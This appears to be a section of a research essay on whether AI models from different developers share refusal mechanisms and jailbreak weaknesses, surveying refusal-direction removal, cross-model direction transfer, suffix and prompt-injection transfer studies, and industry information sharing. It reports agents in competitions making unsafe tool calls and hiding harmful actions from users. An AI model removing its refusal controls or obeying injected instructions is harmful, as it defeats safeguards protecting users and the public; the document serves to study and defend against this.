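Running identical copies of a program can also help defend it. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis (2005) proposed that thousands of copies of the same program should monitor for faults and send one another alerts, with each copy doing only a small part of the work. They estimated that 15,000 copies of Apache, a program that runs websites, could monitor it for new faults while slowing each copy by 6%. The method needs identical copies because an alert from one is useful to another only if both have the fault.

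If models from different developers refuse by the same mechanism, every developer would know what to check once a jailbreak was found on one model, and a defence that worked on one would probably work on others. With ten different mechanisms, developers might have to find and repair ten different weaknesses.

Hosted models also avoid the slow patching that left so many Windows computers vulnerable. Geer cited figures from Qualys, a company that scans networks, showing that in each fixed period users repaired about half of the computers that still had a flaw. After three periods, about an eighth were still vulnerable. A company can repair a hosted chatbot for all its users at once. The problem is worse with open-weight models than it was with Windows, because nobody can make people replace the copies they have downloaded.

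But each company has to repair refusal separately, because it cannot copy another developer's changed weights into its own model. It has to train its model against the jailbreak or adjust its filters, then check that the change hasn't made the model refuse harmless requests. Companies can share the repair procedure, but an attacker with a jailbreak that works on all of their chatbots only has to paste the same text into each one. The attacker will usually be faster unless the developers hear about the jailbreak first.

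Some developers share reports of jailbreaks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, partly to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates the members' formal agreement to March 2025 and names jailbreaks among the weaknesses it covers. The sharing is voluntary, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". The protocols may well include repairs, but there is clearer public evidence that companies share jailbreaks than that they share ways of fixing them.

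The agreement also leaves out many developers. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and DeepSeek were not among them. A jailbreak that all six members have blocked could still work on models from companies that never received the report.

Later in 2026 the Forum released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, the scale rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of cyberattack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A common scale should help companies decide which reports to deal with first. But none of the scores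 measures how many developers' models a jailbreak defeats, which is the most useful thing to know about a monoculture. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

A broader scheme is still a proposal. On August 4, 2026, more than 120 organisations in an alliance led by NVIDIA published plans for a confidential exchange of reports on AI security incidents, which could also publish tests and rules for detecting attacks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, warned that when an AI agent gains access it shouldn't have, there is often "no patch to issue". Developers may face a similar difficulty with jailbreaks that exploit a general tendency of the model instead of a particular mistake.

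People outside the companies find many of the jailbreaks, and their reports don't always reach someone who can act on them. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) says that by October 2023 the Forum's founders had pledged to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses. In 2026, AI Frontiers argued that the channels for doing so were still inadequate. The case for one well-guarded design assumes that somebody is guarding it. For refusal, this work is partly under way among six companies and much less organised elsewhere.

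### The view that there is no monoculture

Some people reject the choice between a common design and deliberate variety because they think the models already differ enough. They believe, much as Ranum did about Windows, that separate training leaves each model with its own refusal mechanism, and that a jailbreak written for one seldom works unchanged on another. If so, forced diversity would be an expensive way to get something developers already have. An opponent of forced diversity can use either this argument or the one for shared repairs, but would struggle to use both, because a repair is less likely to suit every model if they all refuse by different means.

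## Do different developers' models refuse by the same mechanism?

The belief that separately trained models refuse in the same way comes mainly from a 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues. They tested 13 open chat models from Alibaba (Qwen), 01.AI (Yi), Google (Gemma) and Meta (Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Qwen and Yi had learned to refuse from example answers, while Gemma and Llama had learned from comparisons of better and worse answers. These models are now several generations old, but most later experiments build on the same method.

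### One direction in each of 13 models

For each model, the researchers compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer, and at several positions just after the user's instruction. Each combination of layer and position gave one candidate direction, so a model with 80 layers and five positions would have 400. The researchers tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one that worked best for both removal and addition, considering only candidates whose removal barely changed the model's other behaviour.

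Every model had such a direction. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction made refusals much rarer. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed how the largest model in each family performed on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, with scores staying within 1.5 percentage points of the earlier results.

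The size of the effect varied between families. Arditi and colleagues also edited the weights of some models to remove the refusal direction, then sent them 159 harmful requests. Three Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84% of the requests, but three Llama 2 models did so for only 4% to 23%. The Llama 2 models were running with their default system prompt, a set of developer instructions placed before every conversation, which told them to avoid harmful content. Without it, they gave harmful answers to between 61% and 80% of the requests. The researchers suspected that the edited models were still following the system prompt. If so, a model can decline a harmful request without relying on its refusal direction.

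These results show that refusal takes a similar form in models from four developers. The same procedure can remove it from all of them, but only by using a different direction for each one.

Two models could detect harm by quite different computations and still represent the result as a single direction, so this shared form is only weak evidence that they have the same faults. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request interferes with the detection, so it would work on both models only if they made the same mistakes at that earlier stage.

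### Several directions with much the same effect

Later work found that refusal is more complicated, even within a single model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute tested whether a model uses different directions when it declines for different reasons. They collected 11 kinds of request that models decline. Some were dangerous, such as requests for hate speech or for help with a crime. Others were incomplete, asked for something the model could not do, or treated it as a person. One kind was harmless but sounded dangerous. For each kind, the researchers computed a direction from at least 32 such requests and an equal number of ordinary ones, using Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

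The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Typical pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crime were nearly the same, at 0.92, while those for a general collection of unsafe requests and for incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.13.

The effects of these directions differed much less. The researchers added each one at increasing strengths and tested the models on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. Refusal of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the models refused nearly everything, almost regardless of the direction. The directions for some non-dangerous requests, such as incomplete ones, worked more gradually. The wording of the refusals varied most. Some directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers, while the one for incomplete requests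 produced short expressions of confusion.

To find out why, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features from a large learned set. They found a small core of features that took part in many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features specific to particular topics or styles. Adding any of the directions apparently activates the core features.

Two developers' models could have similar cores and quite different tails, so a match on one kind of harmful request might not hold for others. In this experiment, removing a safety direction suppressed most refusals in Gemma but worked poorly in Llama. The researchers suggested that Llama has redundant paths to refusal, some of which survived the removal. If so, removing only one direction would not work equally well on all models.

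### Models that refused more after removal

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) disagree more sharply with the 2024 result in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They studied models acting as agents, which can call tools to send a wire transfer or change a student's grade, for example. They put each harmful request to five models from five developers, first as ordinary chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call.

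The researchers then extracted a refusal direction from each model and removed it during ordinary chat. Refusal of harmful requests fell in three models but rose in the other two. The table also shows the results of adding the direction and a measure of how much removing it changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary requests. Arditi and colleagues had rejected any direction that scored 0.1 or more on this measure.

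| Model | Refusal of harmful requests, before and after removal | Refusal of harmless requests after adding the direction | Disturbance from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B (Cohere) | 68% → 33% | 41%, but half the outputs were garbled | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 49% → 33% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (Meta) | 71% → 59% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 78% → 94% | 33% | 1.59 |
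| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 66% → 100% | 1% | 11.34 |

This is weaker evidence that developers' models refuse by different mechanisms than it first appears, because Gupta and colleagues may have picked poor directions for some models. They chose the layer where harmful and harmless requests differed most, which in every model was more than 80% of the way through, and only the direction from Command R7B would have passed the 2024 check. The five models also rank in the same order on both measures, with refusals falling least in the models that the removal disturbed most. The comparison is rough for Gemma, because removing the original direction garbled its output and the refusal figures come from a corrected version of that direction.

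However, better directions were not always available. In Mistral and Gemma, no layer the researchers considered passed the check. In Llama, 11 layers passed, but the researchers had not chosen any of them. Their controls also cast doubt on the small drop in Llama. On 120 harmful requests, removing the refusal direction cut refusal from 69% to 62%, but removing the direction of the model's average activation, which has no special connection with refusal, cut it to 34%.

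The five models were more alike when the researchers measured the direction without removing it. In every model, the signal along the direction tended to be weaker for requests that led to unsafe tool calls. When one request that led to an unsafe call was compared with one that did not, the signal was weaker for the unsafe one 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In four of the five models, the signal was also weaker when tools were available than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models stopped using the tool altogether.

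All five models have a signal that tracks refusal, but its influence on their behavior seems to vary. A tool that monitors the signal might work for many developers' models even if a tool that removes it does not.

### One direction across many languages

Several papers about refusal directions use the word "universal", but they don't always mean across models from different developers. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a refusal direction worked across 14 languages within the same model. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, likewise found that directions transferred well between English and Chinese in one model trained on both.

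A model uses the same weights and coordinates for every language, so a vector computed from English requests can act directly on the activations for Chinese ones. These findings suggest that refusal depends more on a request's meaning than on its exact words. They don't show whether Alibaba's and Google's models have the same weaknesses.

### Carrying a direction from one family to another

To compare refusal directions across families, researchers need a map that translates one model's activations into the other's coordinates. They usually fit this map to the activations both models produce on the same prompts. They then translate a refusal direction from the source model, remove it from the target, and see whether the target stops refusing.

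The result depends heavily on which prompts the researchers use to fit the map between models. Suppose that the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (2, 0) in one model and (0, 2) in another. Rotating the first by 90 degrees gives the second. If the researchers fit the map to harmful and harmless prompts, they will probably find that rotation, because the difference is large in both models. They would find it even if one model detected harm from the topic of a request and the other from alarming words. The translated direction would then be the target's own refusal direction, so removing it would weaken refusal.

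In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) ran a direct test between model families with very different designs. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are transformers, whose attention layers let each token draw on all earlier ones. Falcon-Mamba and the newer Falcon3-Mamba carry information forward in a running summary instead. The table shows how often each target model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request.

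| Source → target | No change | Target's own direction removed | Translated direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
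| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

In most rows, removing the translated direction had about as much effect as removing the target model's own direction, or more. The results for random directions show that general damage alone did not make the models comply.

Bosco and Srinivasan recognised that a flexible map might construct the target's refusal direction instead of translating the source's, so they repeated the test on Falcon-Mamba with a map that can only rotate the activations. The rate of harmful answers was 44% with the direction from Llama and 45% with the one from Mistral. They concluded that the models share a representation of refusal. But they had fitted the rotation to harmful and harmless prompts, and, as in the quarter-turn example, a rotation can carry any direction onto any other. The restriction makes the result more convincing, but it doesn't rule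 out that the map constructed the refusal direction.

Another of their tests is more directly relevant to shared weaknesses. They trained a simple detector of harmful requests on the activations of Llama or Mistral, translated it into Falcon-Mamba, and compared it with a detector trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. They tested both on eight categories of request, leaving each out in turn. The two detectors did well and badly on the same categories, with a correlation of 0.99. On the hardest category, Falcon-Mamba's own detector scored 0.78 and the translated one 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. If the same requests are hard to classify from different models' activations, the same disguises might well work on those models. But the requests in the hardest category may just be ambiguous, which would make them hard to classify with any model.

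The results were weaker for some other designs. In RWKV-6, which also works without attention, removing the translated direction raised harmful answers from 3% to 55%, but removing a random direction raised them to 32%. In Zamba2, which combines attention with a running summary, the effect was very large in one component and small in another.

The experiment also shows that results depend heavily on where researchers read the direction. Llama-3.1-8B resisted removal in the Qatar study, but here removing its own direction raised harmful answers from 2.5% to about 50%. Bosco and Srinivasan got better directions from what a layer adds to the residual stream than from the accumulated total, which most researchers use. Some apparent differences between developers' models may therefore come from the researchers' methods.

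### Maps that do not start from refusal

A more demanding test would build the translation without any harmful requests or refusals. Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, tried to do this with 20 concepts, such as mathematics, legal language and privacy. He measured a direction for each concept in both models, described the source model's refusal direction as a mixture of its concept directions, and combined the target model's concept directions in the same proportions. If refusal is the same mixture of concepts in both models, the result should be a refusal direction for the target.

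Cristofano tested eight pairs of models, six of them from different families, and reported very large effects. Removing a direction translated from a small Qwen model cut refusal in Mistral's Ministral-3-14B from 98% to 2%. Removing one translated from Ministral-3-3B cut refusal in Qwen3-VL-8B from 99% to 5%. In the pair with the most detailed controls, removing the translated direction cut refusal by 81 percentage points, while removing a random direction cut it by 2 and removing a direction for the concept of mathematics had no effect. These results also make it less likely that Qwen3 models in general refuse more after such a removal, as Qwen3-14B did in the study of agents.

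However, Cristofano's 20 concepts include harmful requests, the contrast between complying and refusing, and the stock phrases of polite refusals, although he states that he used no harmful prompts or refusal data on the target side. A mixture weighted towards these concepts would closely resemble the target's own refusal direction, so the test has much the same problem as fitting a map to harmful prompts. The paper is also a preprint by a single author, and it describes one of its targets, "GPT-OSS-20B", as an anonymised internal model, although OpenAI has released a model with that name. The figures deserve some caution until others repeat the work.

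Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, largely avoided this problem. They trained their maps on about 1,000 general questions, writing tasks and requests for advice, without labelling which prompts a model would refuse. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion weights, which make 42 ordered pairs. They used each map to apply one model's refusal direction to another, and tested the second model on three collections of harmful requests. Their maps weakened refusal considerably more than earlier kinds of map.

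This is probably the best evidence so far that refusal directions in different families correspond, because the maps could have learned little about refusal specifically. But the results are averages over all 42 pairs, 12 of which are between two Llama models or two Qwen models. The maps to and from Gemma were also consistently less accurate. A good average could therefore hide poor transfer between some families.

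One result suggests that refusal mechanisms differ between models. Shnaidman and colleagues took a refusal direction from LLaDA, which writes by filling in masked words over several passes instead of working from left to right, and found that it did not transfer reliably to Meta's Llama-3-8B. They concluded that how a model represents safety depends on its design. But even if two models refuse in the same way, a direction from one should fail in the other unless researchers first translate it into the other model's coordinates. Their more interesting finding is that some effective directions in LLaDA and a related model came from positions before the user's request. This rarely happens in left-to-right models because those positions cannot draw on the request.

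Refusal directions probably correspond, at least roughly, across several families of open models, but it is much less certain that the computations leading up to them are alike. Sudakov and colleagues had to train a separate map for every pair of models, so even the positive results show only that the same procedure works across pairs. An attacker would gain little from such a map, because anyone who can read the target's activations can look for its refusal direction without one.

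Defenders may gain more than attackers from translating directions between models. Bosco and Srinivasan compared two directions for a new model with only a few labelled examples, one translated from another model and one computed from those examples alone. With both set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the translated direction caught 74% of harmful prompts and the other caught 63%.

### What open models can say about closed ones

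All these experiments used models whose activations the researchers could read, which nearly always means open-weight models. Most were fairly small. The most capable hosted models may refuse in the same way, but results from a model with 8 billion weights are only weak evidence that they do. Their developers also train refusal with methods that were used on few of the models in these experiments. For example, OpenAI's newer training rewards partial help, which might produce a more graded mechanism than a single direction. In a model that reasons in writing before it answers, that reasoning might also determine whether it refuses, and it comes after the point in the text where these researchers usually look.

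Outsiders can't easily check this, but Sudakov and colleagues point out that the provider of a closed model could build such maps itself. Two companies could compare their models without handing over weights by exchanging activations for an agreed list of harmless prompts, although they might consider even the activations too sensitive to share.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would include recent models from at least five or six developers. Some of the models would be closed, and their developers would run the tests on them. The researchers would fit a map between each pair of models using only ordinary text, excluding anything harmful or that a model might refuse. They would choose the layers and the size of the intervention in advance, using the same rule for every model. They would then use the maps to translate each refusal direction and remove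 it from the target model.

They would need to report every pair separately and compare three rates of harmful answers: *C* after removing the translated direction, *N* after removing the target's own, and *R* after removing a random direction translated by the same map. The share of the native effect that carries over is then

**(C − R) / (N − R)**

A share near 1 means the translated direction works as well as the target's own, and a share near 0 means it works no better than a random one. In Bosco and Srinivasan's test from Llama to Falcon3-Mamba, the share was (25.5 − 0) / (42 − 0), or about 0.6. Researchers would also need a baseline, such as the share between two models that one developer trained separately by the same recipe. If pairs from different developers scored nearly as high, the recipe would seem to matter little. They should also test whether adding the translated directions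 makes the target refuse harmless requests, because a direction that only weakens refusal may simply be damaging the model.

Even a high share would show only that the models represent refusal in corresponding ways. To test whether they share weaknesses, the researchers would have to add disguised harmful requests and record which ones fail to activate each model's refusal direction. Some disguises work better than others, so the models would miss some of the same requests anyway. If this happened much more often than the general difficulty of each disguise would predict, the models would share the kind of weaknesses that make a monoculture dangerous. Developers would already have much of the variety that forced diversity is meant to create if each model missed different requests, even if the refusal directions looked similar.

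## Does a jailbreak found on one model work on others?

An attacker who can only type into a chat window cannot use a refusal direction, even a translated one. They need a jailbreak that transfers, meaning that the same wording works on more than one model. Researchers have looked for transfer since 2023 and found that some jailbreaks worked on most of the models they tested, while others worked only on the original model.

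### Conflicting results in 2023 and 2024

Zou and colleagues reported the best-known early case in 2023. They used a computer search to find suffixes, short strings of mostly meaningless text that could make a model comply when they followed a harmful request. The search required access to a model's weights, so the researchers ran it on open models and then tried the finished suffixes on closed ones. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, recount that the suffixes worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By their account, suffixes made on Vicuna, an open model, raised harmful answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2 by around 24%. (This is a different paper from Gupta, Saha and colleagues' study of tool-using agents.)

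Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), however, found such transfer unreliable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they tested suffixes on 13 open models, and the same suffix often worked on some and failed on others. Models whose safety training consisted only of imitating example answers were very easy to break, while those trained on comparisons of better and worse answers were extremely hard to break, even with a suffix made for that model. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that two models refuse by different mechanisms, because the second may resist suffixes in general.

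Images transferred even less well. Researchers can search for an image that makes a model comply, much as they search for a suffix. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes tests on more than 40 models that accept both images and text. No image worked broadly across them. Some transferred partially between models that started from identical weights and were then trained further, but not when one model had learned to use images in one stage and the other in two.

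### Why text can transfer when other attacks don't

Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to where the attack enters the model. Every language model takes the same text as input, but an image first passes through a separate network that converts it into activations. Changing the image is therefore more like tampering with the model's internals, which differ from model to model.

They proved this for a simple case. Take two networks that give the same output for every input, but suppose the activations of the second are a random rotation of the first's. Any text that fools the first network must also fool the second, because their outputs never differ. An attack that adds a fixed vector to the activations almost never has the same effect on both. If the vector is the most damaging one for the first network, the typical size of its effect on the second, as a share of its effect on the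 first, is about

**√(2 / (πH))**

where *H* is the number of entries in the activation. With 4,096 entries, that comes to about 1.2%, and the small remaining effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

The experimental results mostly matched the proof. Gupta and colleagues optimised strings of artificial activations, which don't correspond to words, to jailbreak one language model. The strings nearly always failed on other models with activations of the same size. They also made text suffixes using two image-reading models at a time and tried them on 14 others. The suffixes succeeded on anything from none to all of the harmful requests, with some sign that they transferred better between models built on the same language model.

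If a text jailbreak found on one model also works on another, the two models respond alike, but they may not compute their responses in the same way. Gupta and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data for similar purposes learn to respond alike even when their activations look different.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on other requests to the same model. In three of the four models, the best predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. How similar the new request was in meaning to the original one mattered much less.

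The push also predicted transfer from a small Llama model to a small Qwen model. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama to show a significant pattern. This is some evidence that suffixes transfer by weakening a similar signal in both models, but it comes from a single pair of models, and transfer was much better in one direction.

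### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared many more pairs of models, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families that ranged from 500 million to 70 billion weights. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies, including role-play, suffixes and disguised wording, with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs. Each model answered each input ten times, giving more than two million answers.

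Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 meant fully helpful with the harmful request. Angell and colleagues called the average of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength, and counted the jailbreak as successful if the highest score was at least 0.5. An input that produced nine refusals and one answer scored at 0.9 would succeed, although its strength was only 0.09. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1, so testing the input only once could easily have given the wrong impression.

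They measured how similar two models were without using any harmful requests. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded one activation for each prompt, about 80% of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. The similarity of the two models is the number of neighbours that appear on both lists, divided by the number that appear on at least one:

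**similarity = shared neighbours / all neighbours on either list**

If the lists share 60 prompts, for example, they contain 140 different prompts, so the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Rotating one model's activations would not change the result, because every prompt would keep the same neighbours. The measure therefore avoids the problem of arbitrary coordinates that makes refusal directions hard to compare.

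The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other. Very similar pairs never showed weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity seems sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary.

However, Angell and colleagues measured transfer with a statistic called AUROC, not with the share of jailbreaks that transfer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the second model was stronger against the first model than a randomly chosen input that failed on the second. A score of 0.5 means that strength on the first model doesn't help predict success on the second, and a score of 1 means that every successful input was stronger against the first model than every failed one.

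A high AUROC can occur with very little transfer. Suppose 5,000 inputs break one model and only 10 of them break another. If those 10 are the strongest against the first model, the AUROC is 1, even though only 0.2% of the jailbreaks transferred. Angell and colleagues also averaged the scores for the two directions, which would hide one-way transfer like that found by Ball and colleagues.

Similar models are also often related, so the similarity score could partly indicate which models had the same safety training. Of the 190 possible pairs among the 20 models, 57 come from the same family, and their developers may have taught them to refuse in nearly the same way. The link between similarity and jailbreak transfer was strongest among models with at least 14 billion weights, but there were only six of these, and three were versions of the same 70-billion-weight Llama model.

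### Training on harmless answers

To test whether similarity itself improves transfer, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make some models more similar. They chose three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair, the student, on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Such training can weaken refusal, so they also trained the student on 5,120 of its own earlier refusals of harmful requests. The teacher contributed no answers to harmful requests.

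Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, in the pair where a Qwen model learned from a Gemma model. On average, the two models went from sharing about 44 of a prompt's 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

Jailbreaks that were strong against the student then worked better on the teacher than before. This was true in all three pairs, both for the original jailbreaks and for new ones that the researchers optimised on the student. The teacher hadn't changed, but the students had become better stand-ins for it.

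This result suggests that similar refusal training isn't the only reason jailbreaks transfer, because copying a teacher's answers to harmless questions should otherwise have made no difference. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text generally, and that two models share these flaws when they represent text in similar ways. If so, changing the refusal examples would leave much of the problem in place. The researchers recommend separate filters instead.

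The experiment doesn't fully establish this. A student that copies 52,000 answers picks up its teacher's style and habits as well as its way of representing text, and any of these could affect which jailbreaks work. Harmless answers might also carry hidden traces of the teacher's safety training. In addition, similarity and transfer did not increase along the same course during training. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

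The training may also have changed which jailbreaks counted as strong against the student. If only the most powerful ones still qualified, they would work better on any other model, including the teacher. Testing them on a third, unrelated model would show whether the improvement was specific to the teacher. The experiment covered only three teacher-student pairs, with each student trained once using one group of settings, and the new jailbreaks were all of one type.

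### Whether models are converging

Angell and colleagues connect their findings with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same internal representation of the world because they are all learning about the same world. The neighbour measure also comes from Huh and colleagues' work.

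If the hypothesis is right and jailbreaks exploit shared representations, developers who train their models separately, without copying each other, could still end up with the same weaknesses. The problem would also grow as models improved.

The evidence for this is still thin. The closer relationship among larger models fits the hypothesis, but it rests on six models. Angell and colleagues also rarely saw a similarity above 0.5 before distillation, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours out of 100, so even fairly similar models disagreed on about a third of them. Two models could also represent the world in much the same way and still make different mistakes. The hypothesis makes shared weaknesses more likely, but researchers have to test for them with jailbreaks.

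### Two public competitions

The best evidence about commercial models comes from competitions in which members of the public try to make them break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan AI, a security company, held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

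The models were acting as agents, and many of the attacks were prompt injections hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page. Obeying a hidden instruction is a somewhat different failure from agreeing to a user's harmful request, because the agent is following the wrong person. The competition also included ordinary jailbreaks. Attempts to get prohibited content succeeded 4.8% of the time when contestants asked for it directly and 15.9% of the time when they hid the instruction.

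The organisers then tried attacks from each model on the others. Attacks that broke the more resistant models usually worked on the weaker ones. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to have the same weaknesses. Most attacks were specific to one model and one task, but some needed only minor changes to work elsewhere. One template caused violations in 45% to 58% of the tasks on three Gemini models, and in 33% on a Cohere model and a Meta model. The organisers warned that different AI systems might fail together.

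*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition in which 464 contestants used hidden instructions to attack 13 models from nine developers. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually conceal this from the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

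Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, unchanged, on every model. The table shows how often attacks that had succeeded on one model also worked on others.

| Model the attacks had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (same model) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on each |
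| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

The top row raises the most concern about monoculture, though it comes from only 44 attacks. Attacks don't work every time, even on the model they first broke. For the Claude and GPT models, reruns on the same model succeeded at least half the time. An attack that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore about as likely to work on another company's model as to work again on Claude.

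The bottom row is much more reassuring, because attacks developed on an open model such as Qwen often work on other weak models but hardly ever on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks on Qwen because none had worked on any closed model.

When rerun on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, 16% of the attacks succeeded. On its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% succeeded, although that figure included attacks that contestants had originally used to break it. A newer model can evidently resist many old attacks, but a substantial minority still transferred.

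One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues took this as a sign of weaknesses in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. But one person contributed all 63 attacks, and contestants could reuse an attack that worked on one model against others, so the results for different models were not independent. The reruns are more reliable because they applied the same text to every model, but an attack listed under one model might still have been developed on another.

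The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave all the attacks to British and American government institutes. Developers may since have blocked many of them. But under this arrangement OpenAI would not receive the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, even though these were the most likely to work on OpenAI's models. Sharing an attack only with the developer whose model it broke makes sense if attacks rarely transfer, but much less sense given these results.

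### A claim about every major model

Security companies have made much stronger claims of transfer. On April 29, 2025, Sestito announced in *Universal Bypass Discovery* that HiddenLayer had found a single technique that got past the safety training of nearly all major models. Her list included models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. The technique combined role-play with another way of disguising the user's request. According to Futurism's *Enriching Uranium With Dr. Cuddy*, it produced forbidden answers on subjects including chemical and nuclear weapons, mass violence and self-harm.

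HiddenLayer's announcement, if accurate, describes the clearest public example of one approach defeating models from many developers at the same time. But HiddenLayer listed the affected models without success rates, so a model could be on the list whether it complied once in 50 attempts or every time. The wording may also have needed adjusting for some models, in which case the technique may not have been a shared attack. HiddenLayer did not report any fixes by the developers. The models it named are all from 2025 or earlier, so the announcement is weak evidence of whether the same technique would work on current ones.

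### Uneven defences

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found "universal jailbreaks" in every system whose safeguards it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 advanced systems. "Universal" here means that one jailbreak works for many harmful requests to the same model, not that it works on models from different developers.

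The report gives some evidence against easy transfer. In one test, an expert needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak that was already public and apply it to a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse. In another test, on a leading model released six months later, experts needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. If the public jailbreaks had transferred to the newer system, the experts would presumably have finished much sooner.

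Protection also varied within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the institute said that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests. A jailbreak might therefore transfer for one subject and fail for another, perhaps because a developer has added a filter for biology alone. The institute attributes most of the differences between systems to how much effort each company puts into its defences. This fits the large differences in cost on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

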